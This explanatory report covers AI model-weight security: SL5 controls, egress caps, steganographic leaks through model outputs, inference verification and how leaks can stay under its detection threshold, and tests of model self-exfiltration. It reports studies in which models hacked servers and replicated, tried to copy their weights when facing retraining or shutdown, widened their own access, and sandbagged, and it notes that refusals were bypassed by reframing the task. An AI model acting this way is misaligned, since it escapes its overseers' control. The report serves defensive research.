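The draft SL5 standard gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form based on the one for US government clearances. People at the middle levels report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, while those who look after the weights accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The draft requires the most trusted staff to be screened again only every 13 months, less often than RAND recommends for the lower level SL3, but it adds intensive monitoring between screenings.

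A private company can't search intelligence files, and it may not be able to vet foreign staff to the same standard as Americans. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any company can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. Until that question is settled, Larkfield should assume that a patient intelligence service could recruit one of its engineers, and should rely more on limiting what any one engineer can do. Vetting also intrudes on engineers' privacy, and some good candidates will decline the job because of it.

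### The site

Physical security keeps out people who would carry the weights away or plant listening devices. At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards look for intruders about every hour and for hidden devices about every month. At SL4, phones and laptops are banned near the machines, and neither one person nor two people together can get in without someone else's approval. SL4 also requires keeping the equipment away from windows and thin walls, because electronics give off signals that can reveal what they are processing.

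SL5 adds armed guards and frequent inspections, and nobody is allowed to be alone with the system. The draft standard takes its building rules from those for the rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Racks that process the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. The shielding is partly a precaution against the model itself, because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might send messages out by varying its electrical emissions.

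A sealed building does not protect the weights from an authorised employee, and power and cooling systems that serve several areas can give attackers a way in. Staff also have to work on the weights in person, without wireless devices or video calls, which is a large change for people used to working from a laptop at home.

### SL3, SL4 and SL5 side by side

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
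| Storage | A few central sites, on dedicated machines | A physically separate set-up | A fully isolated network, or sealed devices |
| Interface | Restricted software | Simple special-purpose hardware | Mostly in person; outside links only where production depends on them |
| Weights in use | No special protection | Confidential computing, when available | Weights that never leave protected hardware, or stay on the isolated network |
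| Suppliers | As secure as the company | Audited hardware and approved software | In-house, or vouched for by a highly reliable source |
| People | Screening every six months | A programme like that for nuclear weapons staff | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support as well |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people, at least ten with experience of state hackers | Also a dedicated group hunting for zero-days |

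At SL3 the security team can rely on well-written software to enforce a rule, but at SL4 it assumes that the attacker has enough zero-days to break any software, so hardware has to enforce the most important rules. Each independent layer in RAND's benchmarks should likewise hold even if all the others have failed, and testers who break one layer count the whole system as having failed.

At SL4, the security team can also veto a product or a way of working, even one that would make money or speed up research. At SL5, the company leaves a broken service down if repairing it would mean connecting an outside device to the isolated network. Measures that hurt productivity or collaboration were the most controversial at these levels among the experts Nevo and colleagues consulted. A laboratory could buy much of the equipment for SL4 and still miss the level because its managers overrule the security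 team before every launch.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

The draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to turn SL5 into something a company could build. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and has about 100 people on its technical side. Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but their involvement does not commit them or their companies to the draft's contents.

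The draft has 43 controls in ten families. All but one are entries from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, with additions for SL5. The exception, an inventory of suppliers, comes from a separate government guide to supply-chain risk. Twenty of the 43 are in two families, one on protecting systems and communications and the other on the supply chain. A company could meet all 43 and still be far from SL5, because the draft leaves out most of the ordinary measures that any highly secure system needs.

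It covers only what takes years to prepare, so buildings, chips and staff come first. A company can tighten its password rules in a day, but it can't quickly add shielding to every wall of a finished data centre. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a laboratory that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to have those features added. A vetting programme needs trained investigators, legal advice in every place where the company employs people, and time to screen all the staff.

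The design centres on a network with no outside connections. This network contains separate "Weight Enclaves" for all work that touches the weights, including training and inference. Only signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can program there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run on confined machines elsewhere on the closed network. Each enclave occupies a single site, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. One speculative workaround is to have couriers carry updates between the sites once a day.

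RAND expected an SL5 company to serve customers from its sealed devices. The 2026 draft allows no public connection, so a company that followed it could not sell access to the protected model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a laboratory to get more and more of its value from using the model internally. A rival state would also have more reason than ever to steal the model.

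The task force's date follows from the same forecast. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. RAND estimated in 2024 that the critical measures might take about five years, which points to a similar date. The task force wants companies to prepare so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking them to work under SL5 conditions now. They would pay for much of the construction early and put off most of the lost productivity until the switch.

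This is a sensible precaution, but it may be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, judged in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that by default SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does. The draft also lets a company's chief security officer certify its buildings, even though that officer works for the people who want the model running. It raises the question of whether such self-certification is worth much compared with government accreditation. The draft says that a misaligned model could act as an insider, but it leaves measures specific to that danger for later versions.

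### Anthropic's ASL-3 programme

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the first time it had used them. The model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution.

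Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's security measures. Anthropic considered six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, the expansion of limited access rights, and the removal of data. It added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list. Some changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviewers and a cryptographic signature, while Claude helps review routine changes to avoid slowing engineers down much. Anthropic also introduced early limits on outgoing data, which it described as its most experimental measure. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its staff, near the bottom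 of the 5% to 10% it had expected.

Most of this closely resembles RAND's SL3 benchmark, but RAND bars even approved users from viewing the weights directly. Anthropic describes an approval process for access and mentions no such restriction. Anthropic also said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

The standard aims to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted state campaigns. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. Anthropic defines a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has that access or can request it. A senior researcher who can request access is therefore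 out of scope. If Anthropic used "sophisticated insider" the same way in its August 2026 risk report, it fell short of SL3 by its own account.

Anthropic had narrowed the standard's scope on May 14, eight days before activating it. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company published the change, and it is better for a standard to admit a gap than to promise protection that doesn't exist. Still, the amendment took the people best placed to steal the weights out of scope just before Anthropic declared the standard met.

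Anthropic leaves out the strongest attackers because it expects the model to add little to their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists, but not for an employee, who could sell the weights to a terrorist group or post them online for the very people the model would help. Calling insiders with access "out of scope" means that Anthropic makes no promise about them, though the two-person rule still makes it harder for them to steal the weights.

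### Protecting the know-how behind the weights

A company that secures its weights can still lose the methods that produced them. According to RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A rival who learns a few years' worth of these methods can therefore do much more with the chips it already has.

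The protections for weights suit a large file, but a method may fit into one sentence. Suppose a Larkfield researcher discovers that showing the model its training data in a certain order halves the cost of training. The researcher can pass this on over dinner, or a visitor might read it off a screen, and a limit on outgoing data would prevent neither. If the researcher leaves for a competitor, they will still remember the method after Larkfield cancels their entry badge. RAND's participants thought leaks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, and employees also give things away by accident in conference talks and casual conversation.

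RAND's defence relies on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. At the lower levels, this is mostly good practice about who can open which documents. The third level adds formal classification and separate network areas. The top two add isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. RAND expects these restrictions to hurt productivity more than the equivalent ones for weights, because they affect how people talk to each other day to day. They could also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers often find these by hearing about each other's results.

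A company can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels, but it can't leave the weights unprotected, partly because whoever has them can work out some of the methods behind them. Larkfield has good reason to put the weights of its hacking model first, because a thief could start attacking hospitals with them within days, whereas someone who stole only the training method would still need data, chips and months of training. Larkfield could aim for SL4 for the weights and SL2 or SL3 for most of its know-how, and keep the strictest compartments for the few methods that would let a rival state catch up.

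## Limiting how fast weights can leave the network

A thief who gets past every access control, whether a hacker, an engineer or the model itself, still has to move the weights out of the network. Stolen emails or source code can go out in seconds, but terabytes of weights take longer. A company can therefore limit the rate of egress (data leaving a network or computing cluster) to stretch a theft from hours to months, which gives its security team time to notice.

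### How long a theft takes

Suppose Larkfield's hacking model has a trillion weights. Companies often run models with the weights rounded to one byte each, so the file would be one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A theft that started at midnight would be over before the day shift arrived. Copying takes about 9 days at 10 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

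A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file. The thief can compress a model more than a company would, because a company needs the result to work immediately, while a thief can repair the damage later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, by compressing it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. The repair took a billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression.

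| Speed of the connection | 1 byte per weight (1 TB) | 1 bit per weight (125 GB) | A tenth of a bit per weight (12.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 28 hours |

The evidence for the middle column comes mainly from that one small model. Qwen2-7B did much worse at 1.52 bits per weight, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test, though it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The last column is speculative because it rests on the finding that the weights of the larger Llama-3-70B change little when compressed that far, and the researchers did not run full evaluations. Larkfield should plan for the middle column, since larger models may well be easier to compress and a thief has a strong reason to improve the method.

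Altering the weights to make them harder to steal has helped only a little so far. In one paper, training a model to resist compression raised the cost of compressing it by 3% to 10%. Another idea is to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. In the same paper's tests, a thief could undo this for one layer with little effort, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

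### Capping the outgoing data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2024, proposes capping a company's total uploads at less than the size of its best model. Even an intruder with full control of the servers could not get the whole file out over the network. Greenblatt reasoned that the model might write about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights, or perhaps ten or a hundred times as many, so its output could fit under the cap if the company could compress it enough.

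The compression relies on a second, weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The strong model runs in an inner data centre, and copies of the weak one run both there and in an outer centre that deals with customers. When the weak model correctly predicts the next word, the inner centre has to send almost nothing. The outer centre fills in the predictable parts and passes on the full answer. Greenblatt thought this could plausibly cut outgoing data a hundredfold, but was very unsure. Keeping prompts, rejected drafts and private reasoning inside would reduce the data further, as would having researchers work next to the servers, behind the same cap. The cable should be unable to carry more than a set rate, and separate monitoring systems should measure what passes through it.

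Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that limiting how fast weights can leave the network could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful defence.

Anthropic's ASL-3 programme includes a more modest version. The May 2025 announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes limits on the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold the weights, but gives no figure for them. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its network would still struggle to copy the weights out before being detected. To set any limit, its engineers had to work out what data was leaving and why, which also helped them detect intrusions. Anthropic saw the controls as a step towards networks with no outside connection,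 which it thought might eventually be necessary.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the limits first among its notable security controls, saying they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The August report includes them among ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known gap.

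Greenblatt's strong version, in which he hoped that all the uploads over a model's lifetime might be too small to carry its weights, now looks out of reach for a popular public model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so one day's uploads would be enough to carry the whole model.

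Better compression recovers some of the lost time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026), the paper behind the post, found that small add-ons trained on particular subjects doubled the compression a language model could achieve without changing the text. By the post's estimates, ordinary compression with a language model extends the one day to about 5, and the add-ons extend it to 10. Asking the model to rewrite its answers concisely gives about 20 days on mathematics and coding questions. The most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers from the strong model, which a weaker model uses to correct its own attempt. This would give 250 days if it worked every time, but on harder tests it fixed only 7% to 38% of the problems the weaker model had got wrong.

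These are worst-case times, in which the thief uses all of the outgoing capacity. A commenter on the post objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. That is right, but a cap has to leave room for busy periods, so a thief could use the spare capacity at quiet times without interrupting anyone.

Larkfield has an easier problem because it has not released its model. If it wants at least 90 days to detect a thief who has compressed the weights to 125 gigabytes, it can let about 1.4 gigabytes leave its network each day. The post's rough estimate, based on about 20 people working on AI safety, is that one team produces 0.7 gigabytes of output a day. The cap would therefore be enough for only two such teams, or 20 if their output were compressed tenfold. If Larkfield later sells access to millions of customers, it will have to raise the cap so far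 that the cap alone gives little protection.

### The text that has to go out

A company can block almost all other outgoing traffic from the servers that run a model, but it has to let the model's answers out. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry up to log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day could in principle carry about 2 terabytes of other data in its output each day.

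If a thief used the channel's full capacity to send weights, the output would be gibberish. Simple filters catch this, including the one in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Steganography, which hides data in ordinary-looking messages, is harder to catch. A sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways, and a compromised server can encode data in its choices among them. The answer still makes sense to the customer, and an accomplice with an account collects the hidden data.

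Hidden data takes up only a small part of each answer, so this is slow. The estimates in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* are for a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of that text for hidden data. The time needed is

days = (model size ÷ compression factor) ÷ (data per account per day × accounts × usable share).

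On these figures, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing it by a factor of 32 reduces this to 188 days. If the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 raised to the number of days. Compression therefore raises that chance from about 0.2% to 83%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection. If that chance were 1%, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. The result also depends on what the service sends. Sending each account one image a day would shorten the compressed theft to less than four days, because images are much larger than text. Larkfield should therefore generate images and speech on separate servers, so that the servers holding its main model send out only text.

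### Checking that the answers are the model's own

Inference verification is meant to close most of the hidden channel by checking that the model would have given the answers the server sent. At each step, the model computes how likely every possible next token is. The server then picks one using a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who has the model, the text so far and the seed can repeat the pick and should get the same token, so a server that picks a different token to carry hidden data leaves evidence.

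*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed around this. The machine that passes answers to customers logs each request, answer and seed. A separate verification server with a trusted copy of the model then checks a random sample. The server can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it again. Because it works apart from the main service, it doesn't slow down customers' requests.

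An honest server can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition changes with how busy the server is, so two nearly tied tokens can swap places. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out differently. The verifier estimates the probability that rounding alone explains a token, and also checks whether the token is among the model's top few choices. Tokens that fail only the first test are labeled suspicious, and those that fail both are labeled dangerous.

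A thief who wants to avoid detection can choose only among the tokens that the verifier accepts. The thief can send nothing when it accepts one token and at most one bit when it accepts two. Rinberg and colleagues added up these limits over 500 real chatbot prompts, instead of guessing how a particular thief would behave, using open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel, a slowdown of more than 200 times. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief first compressed the file eightfold, to 1 bit per weight, it would take only about 25 days.

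The paper gives two false-alarm rates, below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. Because the system judges each token separately, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five false alarms on average at 1%, while about one such answer in 20 would set one off at 0.01%. Either rate would overwhelm a security team that investigated every alarm at a large service, so the company has to combine evidence across many answers. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to do this.

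Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, showed how much the choice of alarm rule matters. They first tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule raised false alarms on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed, because such a server chose only among the tokens the model rated most likely, which the verifier labels at worst suspicious rather than dangerous.

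Their own method examines whole answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches that rounding can't easily explain. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when such mismatches become more common than expected, and triggers an alarm at 200. The overall chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those used for the measurement, so a company would have to recalibrate after a major change.

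The new method caught every attack by a server without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. A server that knew the seed was harder to catch because it could confine its changes to places where honest servers also disagree. On Qwen3-32B the monitor caught such a server leaking about 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed one leaking 0.030.

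At a trillion tokens a day, 0.030 bits per token comes to nearly 4 gigabytes a day, enough to send a 125-gigabyte copy in about a month. The tests covered only 250 answers, a tiny fraction of a day's traffic, and longer monitoring would probably catch more. But longer monitoring won't help if the thief stays within the honest rate of mismatches, because the score never builds up. Where it can, Larkfield should keep seeds away from the servers that run the model. It should also measure honest mismatches on its own systems, since they varied widely between the four models tested.

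### What these limits don't stop

Inference verification assumes that the verification server and the logs are secure, that the thief can't predict which answers will be checked, and that no data leaks through side channels such as the timing of messages. On its own, it detects theft but doesn't prevent it. To help prevent theft, a company can hold back answers that fail the check and generate them again, or slow down accounts that receive too many suspicious tokens.

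Verification also fails if the model itself steals the weights. Suppose Larkfield's model, working as an agent, can read its own weight files and encodes them in its answers. The trusted copy, given the same input, would produce the same answers, so they would pass. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their scheme. The cap on outgoing data still applies, but preventing the model from reading the files would protect Larkfield better.

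A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and a more effective limit makes that route more attractive. It also doesn't protect backups stored outside the area it covers. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic from all of a company's servers. If 10,000 servers each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights, the whole model could be stolen before anyone reacts, even though no single server has sent much.

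A cap on transfer speed protects smaller models less. If Larkfield distils its hacking model into a version with 10 billion weights, stored at one byte each, the copy is 10 gigabytes. A thief could send it out at 10 megabits per second in 2.2 hours, the same time the full model takes on a connection a hundred times faster. The add-ons that companies train to adapt a model to private work are smaller still, often 10 to 200 megabytes. If a small version keeps most of the dangerous skill, Larkfield should store it as carefully as the original and not rely on a cap to slow a thief.

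A cap doesn't stop customers from distilling the model either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers an attack successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they improve its model. At 50 kilobytes each, these would total half a gigabyte of traffic that the company sent out on purpose. An intruder might also run the model unsupervised on the company's own machines, without moving the weights. Greenblatt thought this was probably much less bad than losing the weights, but still a serious problem.

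If a copy gets out, a hidden mark in the weights can help the company trace it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a 128-bit mark that records when and where a copy was made. Computing the mark for one layer takes a tenth of a second, and investigators could still read it after further training. The researchers did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

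## Testing whether a model could copy itself out

Unlike a human thief, a model that copies itself out of Larkfield's network doesn't already have somewhere to run the weights. It must be able to pay for a computer or break into one, set up a copy there, and keep it running. Researchers can test most of these steps without letting anything escape.

### Five steps

| Step | What the model has to do | Main obstacle |
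|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Reach the files that hold them | The company's access controls |
| Move them | Send up to terabytes out of the network | Limits on outgoing data |
| Obtain computers and money | Rent servers, or break into them | Cost, identity checks, and a shortage of suitable machines |
| Install and run | Set up the weights and the agent software on the new machine | A long technical job that can fail in many places |
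| Persist | Keep running once people start looking | Owners can switch their machines off |

Whether a model can take the first step, obtaining its own weights, depends mostly on the access the company gives it. As *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to a file system could copy the file that holds them. An agent without that access has to break in, as any other intruder would.

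Running the copy takes a lot of memory, because a model works at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. Larkfield's hacking model takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At two bytes per weight, the model would need two such servers. A copy compressed to 125 gigabytes would fit on two 80-gigabyte chips but would probably be less capable.

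A model escapes only if it has the opportunity, tries, and is able to succeed:

chance of escape = chance of access × chance of an attempt, given access × chance of success, given an attempt.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the problem in nearly the same way. It lists self-exfiltration among six ways Claude Mythos Preview could do serious harm, and estimates separately whether the model would attempt them and whether the attempts would succeed despite the company's controls. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic said the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the report considered, and that limited access alone could not rule out any of the six.

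Suppose Larkfield runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and 1% of them can reach the weights. If the model tries to copy itself in one out of every 10,000 sessions with access, Larkfield should expect an attempt about every ten days. Limiting access to ten sessions a day would lengthen that interval to nearly three years. Larkfield can make that change by itself in an afternoon, without knowing anything new about the model.

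Most published tests measure only the last factor, because the researchers order the model to copy itself and give it the files.

### Tests of ability up to 2025

ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, made the first serious attempt. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which the researchers thought easier than surviving unaided on the internet. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to using a fake email to steal the login of a real student, who had consented. The agents completed 9 of 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks. One agent researched the wrong person for the fake email. Another tried to make sure its own software would restart after a crash, but issued a command that would have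 shut it down.

A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported much more success in their paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the machine they were already using. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. Neither model refused. The title overstates the result, though, because each agent started in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with room for a second copy, so the trials tested little besides installation.

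The same group (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then widened the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The agent still had access to the target device from the start, but the device had only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion.

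RepliBench, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the sequence. Its 20 evaluations test whether a model can obtain weights and computers, install a copy and keep it running. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computers and worst at installing themselves and keeping access to a machine.

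RepliBench tests each skill separately, but a real escape needs all of them in a row. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### Hacking and copying in one run

All of these scores are now out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the test from 2026 that comes closest to the full sequence. The researchers put an agent on one server and a website with a security flaw on another. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break in, find the login details and set up a working copy of a model on the second server. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

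| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
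| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy theirs, which stay on their makers' servers, so they copied the 119 gigabytes of weights for Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that it can install a large model on a server it has hacked, but the test didn't measure whether it could obtain its own weights.

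Over nine months, Claude improved mostly at the tedious work of moving the weights, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights in only 8 and got 2 copies working. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse.

Air and colleagues also let the copies go on copying themselves. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and passed on the original prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. Each break-in used a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. A tight cap on outgoing data would have slowed it greatly.

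The targets were easy to break into because each had a single simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where an attacker could find them. The prompt also gave the target's address, whereas an escaped model would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable chips. The researchers thought this search was probably the main real-world bottleneck, but they did not test it.

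The hacking would probably not delay today's best models for long. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra meets this threshold. Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The scores from early 2026 are best treated as a minimum for newer models. Larkfield's model is unusually good at hacking, so the company should assume it could break into a server and install itself there, and should focus on keeping the weights from it.

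Companies now give autonomous replication less weight in their rules. Anthropic's first policy treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the July 2026 version has no separate threshold for it. OpenAI still studies autonomous replication but, according to Air and colleagues, no longer delays releases because of it.

### Whether a model would try

The ability to self-replicate matters much less if no model uses it without being told to. By late 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Other researchers have seen attempts, but only in situations they had set up to encourage them.

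The highest rates of attempted self-copying come from a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which Air and colleagues summarise. Greenblatt's team fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another 2024 study, Meinke and colleagues told frontier models that they would be replaced, and some sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server.

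These rates don't predict how often models would try to escape in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the threat, gave the model a means of escape and, in Greenblatt's case, first trained it on the story. A model may also go along with a scenario it finds implausible, much as it would continue a piece of fiction. Still, the results show that models trained to be helpful can have some tendency to try to escape. The threat is also realistic, since companies do retrain and replace their models, and models can read about it.

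Some tests give the agent an ordinary job instead of a threat. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, agents controlled a cluster of machines under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that agents have deployed. Copying in such a test is hard to interpret. Engineers normally add copies to keep a busy service running, so the agent may simply be doing its job well.

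Pan and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity in 2025 by giving the agent an unrelated task and leaving signs that people intended to shut it down. In some trials the agent copied itself to another device without being told to. This is better evidence that the agent was inclined to copy itself, but the researchers reported successful cases without saying how often they occurred. The shutdown test in their 2024 study is much weaker evidence because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the agent to replicate before shutting down.

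Developers' own documents give a more mixed picture than the staged tests. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals, but it had seen the model take improper actions to finish difficult tasks, such as widening its own access when something blocked it. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Neither finding is about copying weights, but Anthropic's suggests how an escape could begin without any wish to survive. A Larkfield agent that keeps running out of computing power during a long calculation might move itself to a bigger machine because that looks like the quickest way to finish.

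### Reading a negative result

If Larkfield's model never makes a working copy of itself in testing, the testers may not have got the best out of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models completed few of the tasks related to replication, and then Pan and colleagues at Fudan succeeded with weaker models. They attributed the difference to their agent software, which made the model plan three steps ahead and note what it still lacked. Their task was also easier in some ways, so the software can't be the whole explanation. But Air and colleagues found that when a run failed after the break-in, it was usually because the agent ran out of room in its working memory or a file transfer timed out, and better software could fix both. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results set no upper limit on what a model could do, since other people might build better tools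 around it or train it further.

Small samples are another problem. GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs that it didn't refuse, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. If it were, an agent that could try again every hour would probably succeed within a day or two.

Refusals should be analyzed separately from failed attempts. GPT-5.4's success rate is 33% if refused runs are left out and 15% if they are counted. The 33% figure measures ability better, and is the one to use if someone might steal the weights and train the refusals away. The 15% figure depends on how the researchers worded the request. Qwen models often refused to break into a server, but Air and colleagues could get around this by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation.

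A model might also recognise the test and hold back. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test). It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. That result rules out only rates above roughly one in 900, and the search relied on models writing down what they intended. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to. Astra's system card says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic has considered a worse case, in which a misaligned model decides it can't risk getting caught and behaves well for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because it would have expected some of them to slip up.

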